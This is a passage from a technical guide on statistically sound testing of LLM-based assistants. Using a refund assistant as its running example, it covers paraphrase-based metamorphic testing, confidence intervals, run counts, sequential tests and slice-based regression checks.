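Version C asks for information, so an assistant that explains the rules and pays nothing has responded correctly. The tester therefore removes Version C. A person who knows the shop's rules should check the versions before seeing the assistant's replies, because afterwards it is tempting to blame the rewording for every failure.

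The harness then runs the remaining versions.

```python
for wording in [original, A, B]:
    for attempt in range(10):
        world = fresh_copy(scenario.starting_state)
        transcript = run(assistant, wording, world)
        decisions[wording].append(decision(transcript, world))
```

The original gets as many runs as the others, to measure how much the assistant varies when the wording stays the same. The function `decision` reduces each run to what matters to the shop: the order number and amount of any new refund or, if there is none, whether the assistant refused, asked a question or passed the case to a person. Comparing the replies as strings would report a violation for almost every pair, an extreme case of the rigid matching that Hua and colleagues criticize.

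*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) applies the same principle to agents under the name "action metamorphic relations". Two descriptions of a task form a pair if they should leave the system in the same final state, whatever steps the agent takes. One transformation replaces a date with a relative time such as "tomorrow", which makes a valid pair only if the harness also fixes the clock. Agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 155 of 160 runs with the original descriptions and 141 of 160 with the most heavily altered ones. The drop doesn't measure the effect of paraphrasing alone, because the altered descriptions also included irrelevant details and mid-task corrections, and it comes from only 20 tasks.

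### A rewording that changes the case

Suppose another customer paid cash and the shop has no record of the sale. On 14 March the customer writes, "I bought these boots 31 days ago. Can I have a refund?" The limit is 30 days, so the assistant should refuse. A model then rewrites the message in a casual style, changing "31 days ago" to "about a month ago".

That change alters the correct decision, although most readers would accept it. A month before 14 March is 14 February, which is only 28 days earlier and within the limit. An assistant that refuses the first version and asks for a receipt after the second is therefore right both times. The test still reports a violation because the decisions differ. This is a false alarm, since the two messages don't mean the same thing under the shop's rules and R_i never held.

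In Dana's scenario the same change would be harmless, because the assistant can read the purchase date in the order record. So whether a rewording preserves the case depends on the starting state as well as on the two sentences. The vague message about the boots is still useful as a separate scenario that tests whether the assistant finds out the date before deciding.

Whether a failure means a fault also depends on how finely the test distinguishes results. Zheng and colleagues expect "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent" to receive the same label (positive, neutral or negative). Cho and colleagues treat a similar change, from "great" to "superb", as one that may legitimately raise a numerical sentiment score.

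### What half a million tests found

Cho and colleagues ran the largest study of the method on language models. Their program, LLMorph, implements 36 of the 191 relations. They used these to test GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2 (an open model) on four tasks: answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and identifying how two things in a text are related. They ran 561,267 tests, each with a source input and at least one follow-up.

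In one example from *LLMORPH*, the program gave GPT-4o the sentence "The area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque", asked which geological features glaciers form, and told it to write "unknown" if the passage didn't say. The model correctly wrote "unknown", but after the program added some random spaces, the model wrote "cirque". The mismatch exposed the error without anyone telling the program the right answer.

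On average, the outputs violated the relation in 18% of tests. The rate was 14% for GPT-4 and 21% for Hermes 2, but varied far more between relations, from 0% to 80%.

The researchers then read a sample of the violations (967 according to the results section, 937 according to the introduction) and judged that 62% were real faults. The rest were false alarms, whose share ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and the task. The most common cause was the transformation. For example, a relation that adds spelling mistakes turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile. Other false alarms came from comparing the outputs. LLMorph treats two free-form answers as equivalent if another model gives them a similarity score of at least 0.8. In the question-answering task, 31% of the false alarms occurred because "unknown" and another answer with the same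 meaning scored below 0.8.

Cho and colleagues argue that such errors are hard to avoid with language. A relation in arithmetic is exact, but one such as "replace keywords with unrelated terms" doesn't specify which words are keywords or which terms are unrelated. Zheng and colleagues define a metamorphic relation as a condition that must hold if the system is correct. Many relations for language meet that definition only approximately, so a violation is a reason to examine the pair but doesn't prove a fault.

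The test data included correct answers, so the results could be compared with ordinary testing. In about 27% of tests, the outputs satisfied the relation even though the answer to the source input was wrong. In another 11%, the outputs violated the relation even though the source answer was right, probably because the model got the follow-up wrong. Checking only the source answers would have missed this 11%. Paraphrase tests are therefore useful alongside scenarios with known outcomes, but a poor replacement for them.

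These models are now old, and no comparably broad study covers the current ones. The researchers changed only the input text and kept the prompt fixed, so their results are relevant to how customers word their messages but don't show what happens when a developer edits the prompt. Hermes 2 also wrote the paraphrases, and a stronger model might have produced fewer invalid ones.

A failure that happens in every run is a reason to reread the rewording, which may have changed the case being tested. Cho and colleagues reran 99,099 failed tests until each had ten runs, and 28% failed in all ten. In the sample they had checked by hand, 21% of the real faults failed every time, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by a changed input. As with the boots, if two messages describe different cases, a good assistant will treat them differently in every run.

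### Filtering out invalid rewordings

A person can check three rewordings, but not thousands. Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, tested a two-part automatic filter. The first part uses a small model to estimate the probability that one sentence follows from another, in both directions.

```
score = the smaller of
        P(the rewording follows from the original)
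        P(the original follows from the rewording)
```

Both directions matter because a rewording can leave something out. "About a month ago" follows from "31 days ago", but "31 days ago" doesn't follow from "about a month ago", so the probability for the second direction should be low. The other part of the filter rejects a rewording that is much less predictable to a language model than the original, which usually means its grammar is broken.

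The filter removed most of the apparent failures. In one experiment, Chen and Besenk deleted the word that most influenced a small model's classification of a film review. The classification changed in 17.57% of cases before filtering and 1.71% after. This is an extreme example, because deleting a word like "superb" from a review often does change its meaning. When a language model removed or softened the word more carefully, the filter lowered the rate from 7.10% to 2.54%.

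People judged whether a sample of the rewordings kept the right label. Of the 189 that the two-way check had accepted, 179 (94.7%) did. The check had also rejected 66 of the 245 valid rewordings in the sample, a loss that is acceptable when a model can easily write more.

The filter has limits for a refund assistant. Chen and Besenk tested only small models that sort texts into a few categories. They set the threshold for the two-way score at only 0.08, where the number of failures levelled off. One of their illustrative examples changes "It provides a fresh perspective" to "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". It scores 0.65, so the filter would accept it, although a favourable comment has become an unfavourable one. The grammar check could also reject "shoes dont fit, refund pls", which is the kind of message a shop needs to test.

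A simpler approach is to ask a large model whether two texts mean the same thing. *Bias Testing and Mitigation in Black Box LLMs using Metamorphic Relations* (2025) used Claude 3 Opus for this check and removed 41 rewordings, or 7.7%. A model might well answer yes for "31 days ago" and "about a month ago", though the difference could change a refund decision. For a refund test, the tester can instead give the model the shop's rules and the starting state, then ask whether the same decision would be right for both messages.

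### Separating wording from chance

Even a valid rewording can produce a different decision by chance. Subtracting the disagreement due to chance, as Bellibatlu and colleagues did for model judges, shows how much of the disagreement comes from the wording. Disagreement here means the share of pairs of runs that lead to different decisions.

```
effect of wording = disagreement between wordings − disagreement between repeats
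```

Here are two invented results for a polite and a hurried version of Dana's request, with ten runs each. The repeat figure is the average for the two versions.

| | Refunds, polite | Refunds, hurried | Repeats disagree | Wordings disagree | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant 1 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 47% | 42% | −5 points |
| Assistant 2 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 27% | 60% | 33 points |

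Assistant 1 is unreliable, but there is no sign that the wording matters. With so few runs, the difference can fall slightly below zero by chance. A tester who ran each version only once would still have seen a violation 42% of the time and probably blamed the hurried style. For Assistant 2, the wording clearly matters.

The subtraction makes moderate effects look small. When there are only two possible decisions, the excess disagreement is, on average, the square of the difference between the two refund rates. If an assistant gives a refund in 100% of runs for one wording and 70% for another, the rates differ by 0.3 but the excess disagreement is only 0.09. When the tester knows the right outcome, comparing the pass rates directly is clearer. Disagreement is more useful when nobody knows the right outcome, or when a wording helps in some scenarios and hurts in others, so that the average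 pass rate hardly changes.

Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measured both kinds of disagreement. Their puzzles describe a line of people and ask whether one person is in front of another. In the reworded version, the sentences are reordered, and "Amy is in front of Bob" might become "Bob is behind Amy".

| Model | Repeats disagree | Wordings disagree | Difference |
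|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.3% | 14.3% | 8.0 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.6% | 12.1% | 8.5 points |

For GPT-5, nearly half of the disagreement between wordings would have occurred without any rewording. Jiang and Zhai also shuffled the sentences without rephrasing them, which changed the accuracy of the GPT models by at most 1.4 points, so the rephrasing caused most of the loss. On puzzles with up to 1,024 names, the newer GPT-5.4 gave the same answer to both versions 99.4% of the time with high reasoning effort and 79.2% of the time with none. A team should therefore measure the effect of rewording at the reasoning setting its customers get.

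LLMorph's relations include a similar control, which resubmits the same input unchanged. The outputs violated it in 10% of tests, compared with 17% for paraphrases. The paraphrase tests included a larger share of the two tasks with the lowest failure rates, so paraphrasing probably added more than 7 percentage points. Cho and colleagues conclude from their reruns that random variation isn't a major concern, but given the 10% rate for unchanged inputs, it seems to contribute to many of the violations.

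Sometimes an apparent effect is almost entirely noise. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), one change to a model judge's set-up altered 20.7% of the outcomes on coding prompts, only 2.2 percentage points more than the disagreement between repeats (95% interval −0.4 to 5.0).

If a test changes one detail, ordinary paraphrases provide a stricter comparison than repeats. Suppose a shop wants to know whether the assistant treats customers differently because of their names. Changing "Dana" to "Mohammed" also changes the text, and any small change may alter some decisions. *Compared to What?* (2026) examined tests of this type. Of 14 effects that stood out from the variation between repeats, 12 didn't stand out from the effect of a paraphrase. The two comparisons used different statistics, which may account for some of the drop. Still, a shop that finds 8% of its decisions change with the name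 should check how many change when it only rewords the message.

Repeating a question can't replace rewording it. Companies that track whether language models recommend their brand commonly ask each question about five times and average the results, according to *Where Does the Noise Come From?* (Żatuchin, 2026). This reduces the variation between runs, but not the variation due to the wording, the choice of model or the language of the question. Which source matters most depends on what the tester measures. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase and Gonnermann-Müller, 2026), the prompt explained 36% of the variation in the quality of models' ideas but only 4% of the variation in their number. Differences between runs of the same model and prompt explained 34% of the variation in number. The prompts differed in more than wording,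 so these shares don't apply directly to paraphrases.

If a violation remains after the tester has reread the rewording, checked the comparison and allowed for chance, the assistant has a fault. Finding the cause is harder than in ordinary software, where a failing test often leads to a particular piece of code. Terragni suggests changing the prompt, filtering the output or adding other safeguards, but notes that the problem may lie in the model itself, which may need further training. For example, if Dana's assistant misses refunds when messages are short, the shop's developers could have ordinary code look up the customer's recent orders and add them to every request. They can then rerun all the wordings, including those that already worked.

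## How many runs does a verdict need?

If the refund assistant passes Dana's scenario in 18 of 20 runs, its observed pass rate is 90%, but a true rate of 80% or 95% could easily produce the same count. The number of runs a team needs depends on the size of the drop it wants to detect. Twenty runs are enough to show that a scenario has stopped working altogether. Detecting a drop from 90% to 80% takes about 100 runs if the team already knows the old rate, and more than 200 runs of each version if it has to estimate both rates.

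### The range around a pass rate

Testers express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range that comes from a method which captures the true rate in 95% of repeated experiments. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, urged developers to report such ranges for language models and adapted the formulas that other sciences use. The simplest is:

```
standard error = √( pass rate × (1 − pass rate) / runs )
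95% interval   = pass rate ± 1.96 × standard error
```

For 18 passes in 20 runs, this gives a range from 77% to 103%, which is impossible. For 20 passes in 20 runs, the range has no width at all, as if twenty successes proved that the assistant never fails. The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which holds for large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated results for which they knew the true rates. With 100 results, the supposed 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval instead:

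```
centre     = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)
half-width = z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) / (1 + z²/n)
```

Here p is the observed pass rate, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96. For Dana's scenario, the centre is 0.836 and the half-width is 0.137, so the interval is about 0.70 to 0.97. For 20 passes in 20 runs, it is 0.84 to 1. Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian interval, calculated by starting with every pass rate equally likely and updating on the results. It gives almost the same range for Dana's scenario and extends more easily to complicated data.

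Halving the width of the confidence interval for a pass rate takes about four times as many runs. With 90 passes in 100 runs, the 95% Wilson interval is 0.83 to 0.94, and with 180 passes in 200 runs it is 0.85 to 0.93.

### Succeeding once or succeeding every time

A pass rate describes a single attempt. If a product allows several attempts, the relevant measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. If it has to work repeatedly, the relevant measure is pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed.

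```
pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k        with p = 0.75 and k = 3:  1 − 0.25³ ≈ 0.98
pass^k = p^k                  with p = 0.75 and k = 3:  0.75³ ≈ 0.42
```

Anthropic suggests pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, for tools where one success is enough. For agents that have to be consistent, it suggests pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed. A coding tool can write three versions of a function and keep one that passes, but only because the function has tests. Pass^k suits the refund assistant because every customer's refund has to be right. At a pass rate of 75%, the chance that three customers all get the right result is about 42%.

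For a whole suite, the harness should calculate pass^k separately for each scenario and then take the average. If one scenario always passes and another passes half the time, the mean pass rate is 75%, but the average pass^3 is 56%, not 42%. The order of the calculation matters because the same mean can come from very different patterns. Rabanser and colleagues measure the pattern directly with a score for outcome consistency:

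```
consistency of one scenario = (2 × pass rate − 1)²
```

A scenario that always passes or always fails scores 1, and one that passes half the time scores 0. Two scenarios that each pass 75% of the time average 0.25, while a pair with pass rates of 100% and 50% averages 0.5, although the average pass rate is the same. With only a few runs, the score is too high on average. For example, a scenario whose true pass rate is 50% averages 0.2 over five runs instead of 0.

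### Detecting a fall from 90% to 80%

To choose a number of runs, a team must decide how much risk it will accept of a false alarm and of missing a real decline. Suppose it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants a 90% chance (the test's power) of detecting a real fall in the pass rate from 90% to 80%. The test is one-sided because the team is looking only for a decline.

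If the old rate, p0, is a fixed requirement ("at least 90%") or comes from thousands of earlier runs, only the new version's rate, p1, is uncertain. Otherwise, the team has to estimate both rates, and the uncertainties add up. The multipliers 1.645 and 1.282 are the points on a bell curve that leave 5% and 10% in one tail.

```
known baseline:
n = ( (1.645 × √(p0(1 − p0)) + 1.282 × √(p1(1 − p1))) / (p0 − p1) )²
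  = ( (1.645 × 0.3 + 1.282 × 0.4) / 0.1 )²  ≈ 101

both rates estimated:
n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × ( p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1) ) / (p0 − p1)²
  = 8.57 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01  ≈ 214 for each version
```

The size of the fall affects the answer far more than anything else, because the formulas divide by its square.

| Fall in pass rate | Runs, known baseline | Runs per version, both estimated |
|---|---|---|
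| 90% to 85% | 362 | 745 |
| 90% to 80% | 101 | 214 |
| 90% to 70% | 29 | 64 |
| 90% to 60% | 14 | 31 |

The smallest numbers are rough because the formulas use the same large-sample approximation as the simple interval. They still support Anthropic's advice that small samples are enough early in development, when each change tends to have a large effect. But with 20 runs of each version, a team would detect the fall from 90% to 80% less than a quarter of the time.

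A suite multiplies these numbers. A complex run by an agent on a leading model costs $5 to $15, Bhardwaj estimates in *AgentAssay* (2026), which describes a free program for regression-testing agents. Bhardwaj's own experiments used short tasks that cost about 3 cents a run. For 50 scenarios and a fall from 90% to 80%, the bill is:

| | Runs | At 3 cents a run | At $5 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known baseline | 5,050 | $152 | $25,250 |
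| Both estimated, old version's runs already saved | 10,700 | $321 | $53,500 |
| Both estimated, no saved runs | 21,400 | $642 | $107,000 |

Few teams can afford the larger sums for every change to a prompt. But those sums pay for a separate verdict on each of the 50 scenarios, which a team may not need. Five runs of each scenario make 250 runs per version, enough to detect a fall of ten points in the suite's average. They will also expose a scenario that has broken completely, because one that normally passes 90% of the time would fail all five runs by chance only once in 100,000 attempts. This cheaper design misses a modest loss in a single scenario, because a fall from 90% to 80% in one scenario lowers the suite's average by only 0.2 points. Judging groups of related scenarios together is a compromise.

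### When every test has to pass

Teams often block a release of ordinary software when a single test fails. If they apply the same rule to an LLM-driven tool, it becomes stricter with every scenario they add. For example, if a suite has 200 independent scenarios that each pass 98% of the time, and the harness runs each one once, the whole suite will pass only about 2% of the time.

```
chance that all 200 pass = 0.98^200 ≈ 0.018
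```

All 200 scenarios would pass in about 2% of runs of the suite, even though nothing was wrong with the latest change. A typical run would have four failures. For all 200 to pass in 95% of runs, each scenario would need a pass rate of 99.97%.

The team could instead compare the number of failures with the number it expects. Eight or more failures would occur by chance in about 5% of attempts, so eight is a reasonable threshold for an alarm. But a limit on the total can hide a serious problem, because every failure counts the same. If the assistant now always alters a stranger's order in one scenario, that adds only one failure to the total, so the team should still block the release for a failure of that kind.

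### Many verdicts at once

Running each scenario many times and testing whether its pass rate has fallen creates a similar problem. A p-value is the chance of a result at least as bad as the observed one if nothing has changed. If the team raises an alarm whenever a p-value is below 5%, a check of 50 unchanged scenarios produces 2.5 false alarms on average, and at least one 92% of the time.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so with 50 tests a scenario needs a p-value below 0.1%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in the suite to at most 5%. Bhardwaj uses a refinement, the Holm–Bonferroni method, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with 5%/50, the next with 5%/49, and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold. It gives the same protection and sometimes detects a loss that the plain correction misses.

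Both methods need more runs. At the 0.1% level, detecting the fall from 90% to 80% takes about 478 runs per version instead of 214. Accepting the false alarms at first and then rerunning only the flagged scenarios takes fewer runs. The second verdict should use only the new runs, because the harness flagged these scenarios for their bad results and the old runs would bias the answer.

Even with the Holm–Bonferroni correction, a large suite of healthy scenarios can rarely pass. In AgentAssay, a suite passes only if every scenario receives a pass verdict. If each healthy scenario has a 95% chance of receiving one, a suite of 50 passes only 8% of the time.

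### Comparing two versions on the same scenarios

Some scenarios are harder than others, and a comparison is more precise if both versions face the same ones. Suppose a suite of 200 scenarios runs once with the old prompt and once with the new one, with these invented results:

| | New prompt passes | New prompt fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old prompt passes** | 150 | 15 |
| **Old prompt fails** | 5 | 30 |

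The pass rate fell from 82.5% to 77.5%. Of the 200 scenarios, 180 gave the same result both times, so they don't help show which prompt is better. Of the 20 that changed, 15 got worse. If the prompts were equally good, each change would be as likely to go one way as the other, and 15 or more out of 20 would get worse only 2.1% of the time. If the team instead treated the results as coming from two unrelated sets of scenarios, the p-value would be about 11%, which is weak evidence.

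This is McNemar's test, from 1947. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, used a one-sided version to check whether methods that make a model cheaper to run also make it less accurate. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on 25,282 benchmark questions. Repeating the evaluation, or changing the hardware or serving software, changed 1.3% to 2.8% of the results, and the test correctly found no significant drop in accuracy. Storing part of the model's working memory with fewer digits lowered accuracy by only 0.79 points, but the test detected the drop, with a p-value of about 0.00002.

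The total number of changed results would have been a poor guide, because it doesn't show whether they changed for better or worse. Another compressed version of the model changed 8.7% of the results and lost no accuracy, while the version that did get worse changed 9.0%.

Kübler and colleagues offer three ways to reach one verdict from several benchmarks, and a team could apply them to groups of scenarios.

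- The pooled test adds up all the changes and treats them as one large set. It works best when the damage is spread widely.
- The maximum-drop test takes the group with the strongest sign of a loss, then uses simulation to find how strong the worst group would look by chance. It suits damage confined to one group.
- Fisher's method combines the groups' p-values and falls between the other two.

They raise an alarm if any of the three p-values is below 5%. In theory, this could cause false alarms in up to 15% of checks, although their simulations produced fewer. The choice of test can matter. For one compressed model, whose accuracy fell by 0.11 points overall, the pooled p-value was 21%, but the other two were about 1.3%.

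They also suggest removing questions whose results are unlikely to change. In ten runs of a large benchmark, 5,604 of 12,032 questions always gave the same result, and dropping them would almost halve the cost. This makes sense when checking for a slight general loss of accuracy, but it is risky for a regression suite, where a scenario that has always passed may be the only one that would reveal a newly broken feature.

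Pairing doesn't reduce the 214 runs needed for a verdict on one scenario. Pairing helps by cancelling differences in difficulty between scenarios, and repeated runs of the same scenario are all equally difficult.

### More runs or more scenarios?

Miller separates two sources of uncertainty in a suite's average, the choice of scenarios and the variation between runs of the same scenarios.

```
variance of the average = ( variance between scenarios
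                            + variance between runs / runs per scenario ) / scenarios
```

Extra runs reduce only the second part of the variance. Suppose the scenarios' true pass rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Running each scenario twice instead of once reduces the total variance by a third, and running it four times reduces it by half. No number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds, so any further reduction requires more scenarios.

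A team that wants to know how the assistant will handle refund requests in general has to treat its scenarios as a sample and count both the variation between scenarios and the variation between runs. If it only wants to know whether the assistant still handles these particular scenarios, it needs only the variation between runs, as Wang (2025) notes for any fixed set of questions in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*.

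Wang measured both parts for more than 100,000 pairs of models. In paired comparisons, the variation between runs was usually larger, so repeating runs helped a great deal. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison with one run per problem can detect a difference of about 11 points between two models. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with many runs per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

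Published comparisons of agents often use a single run of each task. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks, with three models and two agent programs. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked, and they warn that reported improvements of 2 or 3 points may be noise. Wang's rule of thumb is that the standard error of the difference between two models is usually about as large as that of one model's score. For two agents near 80% on 500 tasks, that is 1.8 points, so a difference needs to be about 3.5 points to stand out from noise.

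Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the variation between runs. Doing so changes the tool under test, and it can shift the variation from runs to questions, where repeating the runs can't reduce it. In Miller's example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chances of being right are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. At temperature zero, every chance above half becomes 100% and the rest become 0. The variation between runs disappears, but the variation between questions triples. Bjarnason and colleagues found standard deviations above 1.5 points even at temperature zero.

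### Rewordings are not independent samples

A team that writes ten refund scenarios in five wordings each has 50 test cases, but it doesn't have 50 independent pieces of evidence. If the assistant misunderstands the rule about late returns, it will probably fail several wordings of that scenario for the same reason. Statisticians call such a group a cluster. When all clusters are the same size, a simple formula gives the number of independent results that would be equally informative:

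```
effective sample = runs / ( 1 + (wordings per scenario − 1) × correlation )
                 = 50 / ( 1 + 4 × 0.5 )  ≈ 17
```

The correlation describes how closely the results for two wordings of one scenario agree. At 0, all 50 runs count in full. At 1, the wordings always pass or fail together, so the 50 runs count as 10. At 0.5, they count as about 17. With an observed pass rate of 80%, the simple formula for a 95% interval gives a margin of 19 points for 17 runs, compared with 11 points if the team counts all 50.

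Real evaluations show effects of this size. Miller used results from Anthropic's models to compare the ordinary standard error with one that allows for clusters. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was about three times as large. It was almost twice as large on a set of mathematics problems translated into several languages, but only 10% larger on another reading test. Because the effect varies this much between tests, the team has to estimate the correlation from its own results.

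Miller's corrected formula adds the shared variation within each cluster. With equally sized clusters, a team can get nearly the same answer by averaging the results across each scenario's wordings and treating the ten averages as ten results. But ten is a small number, and in simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the corrected intervals were still too narrow with little data. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage.

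Rewordings are still worth running, but they can't replace new scenarios when a team wants to know how the assistant handles refunds in general.

### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

If the assistant fails its first five runs, there is little reason to do another 96. But a team can't simply apply an ordinary significance test after every run and stop when the result looks significant, because each check adds another chance of a false alarm. Checking a two-sided 5% test ten times at even intervals raises the false-alarm rate to about 19%.

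The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, allows for the repeated checks. After each run, it updates a score that compares two explanations: the pass rate is still 90%, or it has fallen to 80%. AgentAssay uses this test. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing the fall, the rules are:

```
each pass adds      ln(0.80 / 0.90) ≈ −0.118
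each failure adds   ln(0.20 / 0.10) ≈ +0.693

stop with a pass at or below   ln(0.10 / 0.95) ≈ −2.25
stop with a fail at or above   ln(0.90 / 0.05) ≈ +2.89
```

Twenty passes in a row end the test with a pass, and five failures in a row end it with a fail. One failure cancels about six passes. Dana's 18 passes and 2 failures add up to a score of −0.74, which isn't enough for either verdict, so the harness has to continue.

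By Wald's formulas, the test takes about 54 runs on average if the true rate is either 90% or 80%, roughly half of the 101 needed when the number of runs is fixed. If the true rate is in between, near 85%, the average is about 80 runs, and some tests take more than 101. The saving assumes that the 90% baseline is known. If it was estimated from 20 old runs, it may be wrong, and a precise comparison with the new version won't correct that error.

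Most teams will set a maximum number of runs, and some tests will reach it without an answer. AgentAssay therefore has three verdicts. When checking a pass rate against a required level, it uses the Wilson interval:

- Pass, if the whole interval is at or above the required level.
- Fail, if the whole interval is below it.
- Inconclusive, if the level lies inside the interval.

If the shop requires an 85% pass rate, 18 passes in 20 runs are inconclusive, and so are 90 in 100, but 180 in 200 are enough for a pass verdict. AgentAssay allows the release after a pass, blocks it after a fail, and leaves the decision to a person when the result is inconclusive. If an assistant's true pass rate is very close to the required level, the verdict may stay inconclusive for thousands of runs, and the person can then decide whether the exact answer matters.

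When comparing two versions, AgentAssay declares a failure only if the p-value is below 5% and the observed fall is at least as large as the team's chosen minimum. The second condition prevents a trivial loss from blocking a release, but it also weakens the test more than Bhardwaj's proof accounts for. If the true fall and the minimum are both ten points, the observed fall will be below ten about half the time because of random variation, so the chance of a fail verdict is about 50%, not 90%. A team that wants to catch falls of ten points should set the minimum at about five.

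### What the reported savings include

Bhardwaj ran 7,605 trials with five models and three kinds of task, for a total of $227. One experiment compared the cost of a regression check under several methods.

| Method | New runs per check | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of runs | 100 | none |
| Sequential test | 22 | 78% |
| Sequential test with behavioural fingerprints | 20.3 | 80% |
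| Full system, including stored transcripts | 0 | 100% |

The 78% saving comes from sequential testing and is close to the best case, because every run in this experiment passed and the test could stop as early as possible. With an assistant that passes 90% of the time, the saving would be about 50%. Because no run failed, the experiment also can't show whether the sequential test catches a fall in the pass rate. Bhardwaj says that experiments with deliberately introduced regressions are still in preparation.

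A behavioural fingerprint reduces each transcript to 14 numbers, such as how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took and how long its answer was. A statistical test then compares the fingerprints of two versions. Bhardwaj reports that this method detected changes 86% of the time, whereas the pass rate detected none. Shorter replies and fewer steps also change the fingerprint, so a change doesn't necessarily mean the assistant got worse. A team can use fingerprints to choose which transcripts to read, but it still needs a grader.

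The step from 80% to 100% comes from reusing old transcripts. A team can regrade them or measure which tools the agent has used without running it again. But if a developer has since edited the prompt, the old transcripts can't show how the new prompt affects the model. Bhardwaj acknowledges this and says that a regression check needs new runs of the changed agent. Stored runs can still serve as the baseline, which halves the number of new runs needed.

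In Bhardwaj's worked example, the full system reduces the cost of checking 50 scenarios from $750 to $11.10, supposedly with the same error rates. But 35 of the 50 scenarios use only stored transcripts, so the new version never attempts them. Each of the other 15 gets about 14 runs on a cheaper substitute model and only four on the model that customers will use. If the pass rate on one of those scenarios has fallen to 80%, there is still a 41% chance that all four runs will pass.

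## What counts as a regression when the model or the prompt changes?

Nearly every new model or prompt breaks some test cases while fixing others, so nearly every change would cause a regression if each newly failing test counted as one, as in ordinary software. The overall pass rate can miss regressions, because gains on one kind of request can hide losses on another. Researchers have therefore proposed judging results by slice, a group of related test cases considered together. A release rule can then limit how far each slice's pass rate may fall.

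### Between one case and the average

Suppose the shop moves its refund assistant to a new model and runs 400 scenarios once on each version, with these invented results:

| Slice | Scenarios | Old model passes | New model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds the shop owes | 200 | 176 (88%) | 194 (97%) |
| Questions about the rules | 100 | 85 (85%) | 94 (94%) |
| Requests after the deadline | 60 | 54 (90%) | 57 (95%) |
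| Orders above 500 | 40 | 38 (95%) | 22 (55%) |
| **All** | 400 | 353 (88%) | 367 (92%) |

The average rises by 3.5 points, but the assistant now mishandles nearly half of the orders above 500, which it should pass to a person. A team that looked only at the average would release this version.

In *CASPER*, Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) define a regression test as failing when performance in at least one slice drops below a threshold, such as the previous version's result. They propose running it after a change to the model, the prompts, the settings, the surrounding code or the external tools.

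Slices that are too broad can hide a regression. If the shop had put the orders above 500 in the same slice as the other refunds, that slice would have risen from 89% to 90% and hidden the loss. The team should choose its slices before it sees the results, because 400 scenarios can be divided in so many ways that some group's score will always have fallen by chance.

### Five models and two sets of comments

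Ma and colleagues argued for slices after studying how updates to OpenAI's models affected the detection of toxic comments. They took five GPT-3.5 models released between March 2022 and September 2023 and treated each of the ten pairs of an older and a newer model as an update. The models labelled 1,000 comments from the Civil Comments platform and 174 discussions from GitHub. The researchers used four prompts: a short instruction before the text, the same instruction after it, a detailed explanation of toxicity, and the short instruction with two labelled examples.

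Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the 80 comparisons. Overall, 10.9% of individual predictions went from right to wrong. Of the updates that raised accuracy, 87.9% still turned at least one correct prediction wrong, so a rule against losing any correct prediction would have rejected most of the improvements.

One update could help one prompt and hurt another. Accuracy on Civil Comments changed after the silent update of gpt-3.5-turbo in June 2023.

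| Prompt | March version | June version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short instruction first | 76.7% | 67.1% | −9.6 points |
| Short instruction last | 74.3% | 74.5% | +0.2 |
| Detailed instruction | 91.5% | 92.8% | +1.3 |
| Short instruction with examples | 73.3% | 77.4% | +4.1 |

The paper's text gives the last gain as 5.1%, but its accuracy figures imply 4.1 points. The best prompt could also change with the model. On Civil Comments, the detailed instruction did best with the first four models but scored 8.7 points lower than the prompt with examples on the fifth.

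The researchers ran each input 20 times at temperature 0.7 to see whether the lost predictions had been unstable. In 63.8% of the regressions, all 20 answers had been the same, so most of the lost predictions had been stable.

In the GitHub dataset, 90% of the regressions were on toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5% of the data. Severe cases accounted for 54% of the toxic discussions but 67% of the regressions among them. The dataset has only 74 toxic discussions, so the exact percentages could easily differ in another sample.

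Averages can mislead even without an update. In the Civil Comments sample, only 41 of the 1,000 comments are toxic, so a program that labelled everything "non-toxic" would be 95.9% accurate, better than any of the 20 combinations of model and prompt. Accuracy on this sample mostly measures how rarely a model flags harmless comments. A moderation team would need to score the toxic comments separately to find out whether the model misses more abuse after an update.

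### Do newer models still lose old answers?

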